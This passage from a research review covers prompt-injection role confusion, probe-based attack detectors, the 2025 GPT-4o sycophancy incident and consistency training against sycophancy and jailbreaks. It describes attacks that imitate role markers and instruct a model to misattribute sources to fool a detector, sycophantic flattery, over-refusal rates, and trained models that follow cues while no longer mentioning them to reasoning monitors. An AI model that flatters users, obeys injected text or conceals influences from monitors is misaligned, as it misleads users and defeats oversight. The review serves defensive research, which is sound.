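| Anything that looks like a marker | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Real markers only | Correct | Correct | Correct |

All three rules work on ordinary conversations, so ordinary training does not favor the secure one. Edelman and colleagues prove that a network with only two layers can follow the secure rule. So although Willison (2026) read the role-confusion study as confirming that models cannot tell privileged text from untrusted text, the obstacle appears to be what models learn in training rather than what their architecture allows.

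They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, which both kinds of imitation had fooled completely, against one kind at a time. Each version did very well on new examples of the kind it had trained on, so it had learned more than particular attacks. But training against imitated markers gave no protection against imitated style. Training against imitated style raised accuracy to 36.2 percent on a few kinds of imitated markers, but did not help with imitations of Qwen's own markers. The model had apparently exchanged one shortcut for another, and still fell well short of perceiving the true role.

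Style is also less dominant than the first study suggested. When Edelman and colleagues asked models where a snippet came from, misleading content rarely fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but imitated markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content.

Attacks that combined both imitations worked on recent commercial models. To separate impersonation from willingness to do harm, Edelman and colleagues compared how often models carried out planted tasks with how often they carried out the same tasks when the real user requested them. In one group of AgentDojo's office tasks, GPT-5.4 carried out 47.8 percent of the planted tasks and 49.8 percent of the requested ones. The figures were 29.7 and 28.6 percent for Claude Opus 5, a difference within the margin of error, and 22.0 and 34.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker in these tests could insert any characters into a tool's output.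 The attack failed on Opus 5 with AgentDojo's default formatting, which alters some characters, but worked again when the researchers switched to another common format.

### Detectors built on role probes

Ye and colleagues asked whether a mismatch between a text's true role and the role a probe assigns it could reveal an attack, but they did not test any defense. Edelman and colleagues built a detector based on this idea.

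They first tried asking the model who had sent each part of a message, and the detector raised an alarm if the model attributed part of a tool's output to the user. This worked well until they added a line to the attack telling the model to say that everything came from the tool. Gemma 4 31B then gave the answer the attacker wanted almost every time, and Qwen3.5-27B did so for about three-quarters of the attacks.

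Their second detector uses the model's activations instead. They trained a linear probe to distinguish tool output from other text, using artificial conversations made of random tokens and no examples of attacks. The software that runs the model always has a record of where each text came from, so it can raise an alarm when the probe's classification doesn't match. This detector separated attacks from clean examples almost perfectly, including attacks that had gotten the model to hide them. At false-alarm rates below 1 percent, it also caught more attacks than probes trained directly on injections.

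This is good evidence for the mechanistic description, because the detector depends on the diagnosis. But the evidence covers only impersonation. A planted email that tells a plausible story without posing as the user could get past the detector. The attacks were new to the probe, but adaptive attacks would be a harder test.

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted the original role probes and tested them on two newer open models, with 2,000 attacks on each. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text, which would be 0.5 for guessing. On Qwen3.6 it was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones, and on Gemma 4 it was 0.80 and 0.76. This supports the link between role confusion and success, although their version measured resemblance to system text instead of user text. A detector that tracks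 how far the model's attention shifts away from the original instruction did better on successful attacks, at 0.95 and 0.89, so a mistaken role may not be the best sign that an attack is working.

Developers can also check the source of a text without looking inside the model. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) examines forged reasoning in an agent's stored memory. Against reworded forgeries, a defense called SENTINEL did no better than having no defense. Checking whether the remembered steps had happened cut the attack's success rate to zero on all three models tested, because the check did not rely on the model's judgment of the text.

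## Sycophancy described as a character trait

"Sycophancy", unlike "prompt injection", is a word for a human character trait, and engineers use it even when they attribute the failure to training signals. In April 2025 it became the name of a fault in ChatGPT, one of the world's most widely used products.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. On the night of April 27, engineers changed the system prompt, which OpenAI says quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

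The new system prompt followed the intentional description, since it told the model how to behave, but OpenAI published no measure of how well it worked. The rollback didn't depend on any description, because restoring the old model removes a fault whatever caused it.

OpenAI explained the failure twice. Its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was mostly about ChatGPT's "default personality". OpenAI said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback, and promised that users would be able to choose among several personalities. The second account, on May 2, was about reward signals. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several signals, such as whether it is correct and whether users like it, and combines the scores using weights. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of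 which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy down.

A made-up example shows how changes that are harmless alone can together favor flattery. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on a new one, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the new signal has 15 percent of the weight, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.65. If a second new signal with the same scores takes another 15 percent, the flattering answer wins by 0.69 to 0.68.

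OpenAI's best explanation of the cause was therefore mechanistic. The company called it an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that removes one signal at a time. Neither description prevented the release. The model did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the test and trial results.

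The description of sycophancy as a trait influenced what OpenAI did next more than the mechanistic description did. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat personality problems as a reason to stop a launch. This was sensible because a behavioral test can catch sycophancy even when a different mix of signals causes it. Willison (2025) compared the second account to a good report on a service outage, except that the incident was "an AI personality bug".

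### What people and preference models reward

Researchers had suspected for years that human feedback contributes to sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants and found sycophancy in all of them. When a user responded to correct answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions.

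To find out what the feedback rewards, they took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the more helpful answer. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

*P*(A preferred to B) = σ(Σ α<sub>i</sub>φ<sub>i</sub>)

Here σ, the function in SecAlign's loss, turns the sum into a probability. φ<sub>i</sub> is 1 if answer A has more of feature *i*, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and α<sub>i</sub> is the feature's weight. If two answers differ only in a feature with a weight of 0.24, people choose the one with more of it 56 percent of the time. No feature had a much larger effect. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of people's choices, but truthfulness also made people more likely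 to choose an answer.

Developers usually train a preference model to predict such choices, then train the assistant to score well on it. Sharma and colleagues tested the preference model for Claude 2 on replies to 266 misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic reply, which confirmed the misconception, above a correction with no explanation 95 percent of the time. This comparison favors the sycophantic reply, because another preference model had picked it from 4,096 candidates and the correction lacked an explanation. Corrections that explained the error usually scored above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45 percent of the time.

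Training Claude 2 against the preference model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some forms increased, but Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must contribute too. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that training a Google model to follow instructions made it repeat users' opinions 26 percent more often. The paper suggests that the model had not learned to tell a user's opinions from a user's instructions. This explanation is close to the parser description of prompt injection.

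*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) retested the preference explanation on three datasets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the answer people preferred was more, equally or less agreeable than the alternative.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5 | 39.6 | 24.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4 | 51.8 | 19.8 |
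| Community Alignment | 15.8 | 69.8 | 14.3 |

Overall, people preferred agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right. The datasets differed most on false claims about moral or personal matters, where the more agreeable answer had a net advantage of 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but a net disadvantage of 2.3 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users on an open website, so it is probably the closest of the three to OpenAI's thumbs-up data.

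These results weaken the idea that people generally reward flattery, but they don't rule out the data as a cause of sycophancy. A model trained on data that reward agreement mainly when users are right could still learn to agree with everyone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on the three datasets, so they could not check this.

### Synthetic data and probe penalties

Wei and colleagues tried to teach models that a user's opinion has no bearing on whether a claim is true. They turned labeled examples from 17 public datasets into claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. They added an invented user who agreed or disagreed with each claim, and trained the model to give the correct answer in both cases. Before training, they removed the claims that the model could not judge when no opinion was given, since training on those would only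 have taught it to guess.

They tested the method on Google's Flan-PaLM models with false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the training, all but the smallest model rejected nearly all of them when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user agreed with them. Afterward, the larger models rejected nearly all of them in both cases, while the smallest model accepted them all. The test included no true sums, so it could not show whether the larger models would still agree with a user who was right.

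On three sets of opinion questions, the same training made models 4.7 to 10 percent less likely to repeat the user's view. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, write that only one set improved, a survey about language-processing research, by an average of 20 percent. Both reports could be right, because a 20 percent drop on one set and no change on the other two averages about 7 percent. The survey closely resembles the training prompts, in which a professor gives an opinion on a claim about linguistics. The models may have learned to ignore opinions mainly in that format, a weakness that later work on consistency training also has to address.

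Papadatos and Freedman changed the reward instead of the examples. They trained a probe on the activations of a reward model, another name for a preference model, to distinguish sycophantic answers from others. If *R*(*t*) is the original reward for a text *t* and *S*(*t*) is the probe's score, the new reward is

*R*′(*t*) = *R*(*t*) − λ · *S*(*t*)

They set λ so that the penalty's standard deviation was about three-quarters of the original reward's. Suppose one answer is one standard deviation better than another on the original reward but two standard deviations more sycophantic. Measured in standard deviations of the original reward, it gains 1 and loses about 1.5, so the less sycophantic answer scores higher.

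For the test, a model wrote up to 32 comments on a poem that the user claimed to like or dislike, and the reward was used to pick one. As the number of candidates grew, the user's opinion had more influence with the original reward, from a model called UltraRM, but less with the penalty added. The probe's training data included comments on poems, and Papadatos and Freedman did not test whether the penalty also reduced agreement with false claims. Another reward model, Starling-RM, reduced this bias even without the penalty, so not all reward models favor sycophancy.

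The probe depended heavily on what its designers counted as sycophancy. If they had trained it only on opinion questions, it would have penalized all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. So they added factual questions on which agreeing with a correct user did not count as sycophancy.

### Persona vectors

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues automated the step from a word to a measurement. A developer describes a trait in plain language, and a language model turns the description into contrasting prompts, some calling for the trait and others for its opposite. The developer runs the prompts through the target model and subtracts its average activations without the trait from those with it. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, who use the same kind of direction, write it as

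*w* = (1/|*D*<sup>+</sup>|) Σ *h*(*x*<sup>+</sup>) − (1/|*D*<sup>−</sup>|) Σ *h*(*x*<sup>−</sup>)

where *D*<sup>+</sup> and *D*<sup>−</sup> are the examples with and without the behavior, and *h*(*x*) is the activations on example *x*. To steer the model, the developer adds a multiple of this direction at some layer:

*h*′ = *h* + α*w*

A positive α strengthens the behavior and a negative one weakens it. Suppose the average activations are (3, 1) with flattery and (1, 1) without. Then *w* is (2, 0), and steering with α = −0.5 moves an activation of (3, 1) to (2, 1), halfway to the average without flattery.

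Steering can also limit a trait during training. The developer adds, rather than subtracts, the sycophancy direction while the model trains on data that might make it sycophantic. Because the added direction already produces some of the flattery in the data, training changes the weights less to produce it. The developer stops adding the direction before the model goes into use.

The method combines the intentional and mechanistic descriptions. It uses an intentional word to select the examples, and every later step is arithmetic on activations. If the word covers several behaviors with different causes, the resulting direction will be a mixture of them.

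Steering against sycophancy has had mixed results. Papadatos and Freedman describe an earlier experiment on Llama 2 in which subtracting a sycophancy direction reduced the behavior, but so did adding it. Vennemeyer and colleagues warn that suppressing "sycophancy" indiscriminately can also stop a model from agreeing with users who are right.

### Is sycophancy one trait?

Vennemeyer and colleagues built a direction for each of three behaviors, using arithmetic problems and simple facts that the models knew. Sycophantic agreement meant repeating a user's false claim, genuine agreement meant repeating a true one, and praise meant remarks like "You are fantastic". In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity was about 0.07, so they were nearly perpendicular. The praise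 direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

They then steered along each direction. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points, in the targeted behavior and in whichever other behavior changed most.

| Model | Behavior targeted | Change in target | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
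| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that agreement and praise have at least partly separate causes. It is weaker evidence about defenses because the models almost never agreed with false claims in this test to begin with, so the researchers had to increase sycophantic agreement and praise rather than reduce them.

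The result also explains why steering against "sycophancy" as a whole can work. If agreement lies along (1, 0) and praise along (0, 1), a direction computed from examples of both might be (0.5, 0.5), and moving along it changes both behaviors. A developer who wanted to reduce only one would need a narrower description.

In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) later treated open praise and subtler validation of the user as one underlying tendency to flatter and affirm. This is compatible with their earlier result, which separated praise from agreement with false claims. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that prompting models to be highly sycophantic raised their scores on all three facets of the scale. This shows that models associate the word "sycophantic" with all three facets, but it doesn't show that the facets share a cause when the word isn't in the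 prompt.

*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) tried to divide sycophancy by motive. It had Gemma-2 play characters who agree out of warmth, to win favor or to avoid conflict. A language model that read only the answers identified the motive correctly in 57.8 percent of them, while probes on Gemma-2's activations made no errors from layer 14 on. The probes might have been detecting traces of the instructions that set up each character. They were still 96.7 percent accurate without such instructions, but in that test the situations differed between motives, which could also have revealed the motive.

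All three motives shared one dominant direction, and removing the directions that distinguished them changed the model's behavior by less than 7 percent. The evidence for separate motives is therefore much weaker than the evidence for separating agreement from praise.

### Eager to please or easily convinced?

Calling a model sycophantic also suggests why it agrees. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, for instance, uses a definition in which the model single-mindedly pursues human approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested for this motive in two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim supporting a wrong option, and varied who made the claim.

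The models followed false claims from experts, reference works and tools more often than those from the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy. When the user and a reliable source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Still, an unsupported claim swayed the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

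Shapira and colleagues then told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. A model trying to flatter the user should have less reason to agree when the user won't see the answer, but the user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions. However, both prompts also said that only accuracy would affect the score, which may have removed the incentive to please the user in both. The test also covered only factual questions, and flattery seems more likely when a model comments on a user's work.

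These results favor a different intentional description, in which the model is too easily convinced rather than too eager to please. The matching defense would be to make the model better at weighing evidence, rather than to reduce its incentive to win approval.

To look for a shared mechanism, the team deleted 1,000 weights from each of two models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They estimated how much deleting a weight *w* would raise the loss ℓ on a sycophantic answer as −*w* · ∂ℓ/∂*w*, and chose weights with high estimates that mattered little for ordinary answers. The deletions reduced sycophancy even on new questions and under unfamiliar kinds of pressure, with little effect on general ability. But they also made the models less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

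When Shapira and colleagues repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. When they used new examples of sycophancy, 70 to 85 percent were the same. This suggests that sycophancy and the handling of reliable claims share only some of their weights. The deletions had no consistent effect on excessive praise for a user's work or on validation of a user's moral views. This is the most direct evidence so far that fixing one kind of sycophancy may leave others in place.

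### What the trait label hides

The word "sycophancy" gave OpenAI a behavior to test for before a launch, even though it could not be sure which reward signal caused it. But trait words can also introduce the fault they are meant to describe. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 desirable values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony rewarded not correcting users even when they were wrong.

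They used these rubrics to train Llama 3.2 3B, and trained other copies on rubrics that favored the opposite of each value. After 1,000 steps, the models trained on the values agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposites. The gap had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points at step 10. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. Still, developers who reward a trait by name should check the rubric for hidden instructions to agree.

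A single score for the trait can also mislead. In another comparison by Shapira and colleagues, half of the claims corrected a wrong answer and half contradicted a right one. The table shows the percentage of claims each model adopted.

| Model | Claim from the user | Claim from a reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78 | 98 |

Opus 5 looked far less sycophantic, but it was also much less willing to learn from a trustworthy source. The gap between the columns, a rough measure of how well a model discriminates, was larger for Sonnet 5. Prompts that told models not to defer to the user had the same drawback. Across the four commercial models, the drop in deference to users correlated at 0.87 with the drop in acceptance of reliable sources. For prompts and steering together, the correlation was 0.90 on two open models. A useful test of sycophancy should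 therefore include users and sources that are right.

Describing sycophancy as the model's trait also draws attention away from what the application puts in the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else had little effect, and the user's own profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the question.

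OpenAI had noticed in 2025 that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse. The profile experiment used invented users and questions written to provoke agreement, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But it suggests that developers could reduce sycophancy without retraining the model by leaving the profile out when a user asks for a fact or an honest assessment.

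## Training models to ignore irrelevant cues

An application can leave a user's profile out of the prompt, but it can't delete every opinion, hint or role-play frame that a user types. Developers can train the model to answer as if such text were absent. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) propose this for both sycophancy and jailbreaks in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. The model already responds well to the prompt without the opinion or jailbreak text, so that response can serve as the training target for the prompt with the text included. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) calls jailbreaking, like sycophancy, "a failure of invariance", meaning that the output changes when only an irrelevant part of the input has changed.

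### What to say and what to think

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) introduced output consistency training in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. They had GPT-3.5 reason through multiple-choice questions, then trained it to give the same reasoning and answer when the user also suggested an option. On new kinds of question, the effect of a wrong suggestion fell from 23 to 3 percentage points. The average effect of eight other misleading influences fell from 43 to 27 points. It fell only to 38 points in a control model trained on its own answers to prompts without cues. The training barely reduced the effect of the order in which options appeared. Chua and colleagues suspect this is because reordering the options adds no text to the prompt that the model could learn to ignore.

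Irpan and colleagues illustrate the idea with a sum. The clean prompt is

`What is 2 + 2? (A): 4 (B): 5`

and the wrapped prompt is

`A math expert usually answers (B). What is 2 + 2? (A): 4 (B): 5`

For output training, the original model first answers the clean prompt. If *y* is that answer, training then minimizes

*L*<sub>output</sub> = −log π(*y* | *x*<sub>wrapped</sub>)

where π is the probability the model assigns. Suppose the model answers (A) to the clean prompt but gives (A) a probability of only 0.3 when the prompt mentions the expert. The loss is 1.20. Once training has raised the probability to 0.95, the loss is 0.05.

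Activation consistency training, which Irpan and colleagues introduced, uses no answer at all. It minimizes

*L*<sub>activation</sub> = E<sub>*l*,*t*</sub> ‖*h*<sub>*l*,*t*</sub>(*x*<sub>wrapped</sub>) − *h*<sup>0</sup><sub>*l*,*t*</sub>(*x*<sub>clean</sub>)‖²

where *h* is the activations of the model in training at layer *l* and token *t*, and *h*<sup>0</sup> is those of the original model. The average covers every layer and the tokens that both prompts share at the end, which here are the whole question. The sentence about the expert has no counterpart in the clean prompt, so it drops out. Suppose the activations at the last token of some layer are (1.0, 2.0) on the clean prompt and (1.4, 1.7) on the wrapped one. The squared distance is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and training moves the second pair of numbers toward the first. If the activations on the question match those of the clean prompt,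 the model should go on to write (A).

Before any training, Irpan and colleagues checked this by copying the clean activations into Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, while it processed wrapped prompts. The model avoided the user's wrong answer 86 percent of the time, up from 49 percent without the copying. When they copied the activations at only one layer, the figure was 65 percent.

Irpan and colleagues say that output training teaches a model "what to say" and activation training "what to think". Both methods apply the same mechanistic diagnosis at different places in the network, though the first phrase makes output training sound intentional. The loss in output training is a sum over tokens and requires no assumptions about beliefs or persuasion, and "think" is only a metaphor for activations. Better results from output training would therefore not favor the intentional description.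 Neither method needs a name for the fault, whereas persona vectors start from a trait word.

### The 2025 comparison

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model resisted a user's wrong suggestion, and the attack success rate on ClearHarm, one of two jailbreak tests.

| Model | Resists, untrained | Resists, output | Resists, activation | Jailbreaks, untrained | Jailbreaks, output | Jailbreaks, activation |
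|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 54.4 | 2.1 | 16.9 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 71.3 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 72.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 | 76.4 | 11.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 | 67.8 | 2.9 | 52.2 |

Output training and activation training worked about equally well against sycophancy in the Gemma models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was already hard to sway before training, and activation training made no clear difference. Output training was much more effective against jailbreaks. Averaged over both tests, attacks on Gemini succeeded 57.5 percent of the time before training, 5.7 percent after output training and 38.1 percent after activation training. Output training also caused more over-refusal. After it, the model answered 75.5 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful,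 compared with 88.3 percent after activation training and about 94 percent before training.

Irpan and colleagues had expected activation training to be either too difficult or significantly better than output training, because its loss was more mechanistic. They write that this expectation "was wrong". The two methods still changed the network differently. On Gemma 3 4B, output training pushed the activations for clean and wrapped prompts further apart even as the answers grew more alike. A model can therefore learn to answer a wrapped prompt as it would the clean one without its activations becoming more similar.

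### More targets and more threats

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) added two internal targets. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a block called an MLP, which transforms each token's activations separately. Attention training matches where the heads attend on the clean and wrapped prompts, and MLP training matches the activations inside the MLP.

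They also added four threats. The first is prefilling, or writing the start of the model's answer for it. In the second, the user rejects every answer for 20 turns, which leads Gemma models to write increasingly distressed replies. In the third, a prompt full of biographical facts about someone, such as Hitler, leads the model to adopt that person's identity. In the fourth, a system prompt revives misbehavior from earlier training on harmful data.

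The table covers the threats on which Gautam and colleagues compared most of the methods. The sycophancy column gives the effect that misleading cues still have after training, as a fraction of their effect on the untrained model. The jailbreak column gives the percentage of attacks that succeed on ClearHarm, and the prefill column gives how many percentage points a prefill adds to compliance. The last column gives the percentage of replies to everyday prompts at turn 20 that a judge model rated highly distressed.

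| Training target | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Prefill | Rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 35 | 44 | 62 |
| Output | 0.78 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Activations | 0.04 | not tested | 65 | 90 |
| MLP | 0.19 | 37 | 0 (with output training) | 89 |
| Attention | 0.02 | 27 | 41 | 85 |

Training on internal targets did best on sycophancy. Attention training was the only method that reduced jailbreaks on average, but it raised attack success from 6 to 27 percent on Qwen3 4B, which had refused nearly everything before training. Output training did best on prefills and rejection.

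An internal loss that compares activations on the request fails against prefills because the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. A prefill comes after the request, so the activations on the request are identical with and without it, and the loss has nothing to correct. Anyone who knew this could have predicted the failure without running the experiment, while describing the model as persuaded by its own opening words gives no reason to expect it.

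For rejection, the clean prompt is only the original question, so most of the long conversation has no clean counterpart to match and the internal target is poorly defined. The comparison was also uneven because output training gave the model examples of calm replies as targets, which the internal methods could not do. Another model had edited some of these replies for tone.

Output training generalized well on the identity attack. With 32 facts in the prompt, Gemma 2 27B adopted the identities of harmful figures 93 percent of the time. After training on facts about Hitler alone, it adopted none of the 44 identities tested, and training on facts about Gandhi worked just as well. MLP training also stopped the model from adopting identities, but it lowered alignment scores from 90 to 60 out of 100 when the prompt contained facts about harmless figures.

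### Why the rankings differ

New threats explain only part of the difference from 2025, because the ranking also changed on sycophancy and jailbreaks. The most likely reason is that output training had little effect in the later study. On Gemma 3 4B, output training raised resistance to wrong suggestions from 62.1 to 74.0 percent in 2025, but in 2026 the corresponding measure of susceptibility did not fall, going from 0.520 to 0.524. The jailbreak training sets were also smaller, with 65 to 175 requests per model, each in several wrappers, compared with 830 to 1,330 examples in 2025. When training doesn't reduce the failure it targets, the method may just need more data or a different learning rate.

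Neither study let attackers adapt. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model. It tested five reasoning models on jailbreaks and prompt injection. On gpt-oss-20b, one set of fixed injections succeeded 4.4 percent of the time after output training and 29.6 percent after activation training. The adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4 percent of the time after output training and 37.0 percent after activation training. Activation training resisted adaptive attacks better than output training on most of the models, but neither method protected Gemma 4 E4B from injections.

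Shah and colleagues point out that output training on a reasoning model has to reproduce hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning. Their version of activation training matches activations at only about six tokens, the markers between the user's message and the model's reasoning. The trained model could still refuse after they replaced its reasoning with compliant reasoning from the undefended model. So activation training on jailbreaks can protect against hostile prefills, even though it can't learn from prefills themselves.

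### Protection against other threats

A model that has learned to ignore irrelevant cues in general should resist cues it never trained on. Gautam and colleagues checked this by training Gemma 3 27B on one threat and testing it on the others. Frustration is the average score on a ten-point scale over 20 rejected answers to math puzzles.

| Trained on | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Prefill |
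|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy (MLP) | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks (output) | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Rejection (output) | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Jailbreak training cut the sycophancy measure from 1.00 to 0.42. The cue description would predict this, and so would an intentional description in which the model learned to stand firm under pressure. Both would also predict fewer successful jailbreaks, but the jailbreak success rate went from 0.49 to 0.51. The training therefore probably changed the model in some other way, as further training of any kind can. In the rejection experiment, ordinary instruction data with no consistency objective raised resistance on a sycophancy test from 0.65 to 0.74, more than the calm answers did. The cross-threat table has no control trained on ordinary instruction data.

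The 0.42 figure for jailbreak training may be unreliable. Its column is supposed to show ratios to the untrained model's sycophancy rate, but the entry for sycophancy training, 0.04, matches the absolute rate in an appendix, 0.039. The untrained model's rate is 0.267, so the ratio would be 0.15. If 0.42 is also an absolute rate, jailbreak training made the model more sycophantic.

The 0.87 after rejection training is even more doubtful. The main text describes it as the attack success rate, up from 0.49, and attributes the rise to the model learning to stay calm and keep engaging when it should have refused. An appendix gives the same two numbers as the share of harmful requests the model *refused*, which would mean the training made the model much safer. The appendix is probably right, since it analyzes the refusals in detail and the paper's list of findings also mentions refusals on this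 test.

The mix-up is a warning that an intentional explanation can fit opposite results. "Stay calm and keep engaging" sounds like a good reason for more successful jailbreaks, but a calm model could equally be one that holds to its refusals. The cue description leads to a firmer prediction, that a model that had learned to disregard pressure of every kind should both refuse more jailbreaks and be less sycophantic. The appendix reports more refusals, but the effect of misleading cues rose from 30.9 to 33.0 percent, so neither description was enough to predict both results.

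### The wrapper-leakage test

Gautam and colleagues had started with a more specific mechanistic hypothesis, which they call wrapper leakage. Under this hypothesis, the tokens of a harmful request attend too much to the jailbreak text around them, which makes the model more likely to comply. If so, attention should shift toward that text more in conversations where the model complies than in those where it refuses.

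One study of three models took up to 200 harmful requests that a model refused in plain form and put them into jailbreak and harmless frames. The jailbreak frames drew attention away from the request, but just as much when the model refused as when it complied. Several other measures of attention also didn't distinguish refusal from compliance.

Next, they kept one request and one frame fixed and sampled 100 answers from each of three models. On Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, probes on activations during the answer could predict whether the model would comply, but simple measures of attention to the wrapper did not capture this information.

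A third experiment altered individual attention heads. Halving a head's output or biasing where it attended had weak and inconsistent effects. Removing the entire output of a few carefully chosen heads reduced compliance with new jailbreaks, while responses to harmless requests stayed close to normal. Some heads therefore help cause compliance, but how much they attend to the wrapper does not explain how they do it.

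The hypothesis did badly in direct tests, yet attention training, the defense closest to it, was the one that reduced jailbreaks on average. These results can both hold because a diversion that occurs in every wrapped prompt can't explain why some attacks fail, but may still be necessary for any to succeed. Attention training could also have worked by affecting other parts of the network. Since either explanation is possible, the defense's success is only weak evidence for the hypothesis, and the direct tests deserve more weight.

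### Following a cue without mentioning it

Output training can also teach a model not to mention the cue. The clean prompt contains no cue, so clean answers never mention one, and training the model to match them penalizes any mention. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, checked whether a model's written reasoning mentioned the cue on questions where the cue had changed its answer. After output training, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b mentioned the cue substantially less often, even when it still changed their answers. This would make the remaining failures harder to notice for someone monitoring the reasoning.

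Imran and colleagues propose training only on how often the model follows the cue. They sample 128 answers to each prompt. If *p* is the share that follow the cue on the wrapped prompt and *p*<sub>0</sub> the share that give the same option on the clean one, each answer receives the reward

*r* = −(*p* − *p*<sub>0</sub>)(*T* − *p*)

where *T* is 1 if the answer follows the cue and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model picks the suggested option 40 percent of the time with the cue and 5 percent without it. An answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.6 = −0.21, and one that doesn't earns 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.14. The reward vanishes when the two rates match, and it never depends on what the reasoning says.

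This method, called rate matching, reduced cue following on unfamiliar cues at least as much as output training did. It mostly preserved the model's tendency to mention the cue, except for gpt-oss-20b on the kind of cue used in training. It needs far more computation per question because of the sampling.

### Ignoring a user who is right

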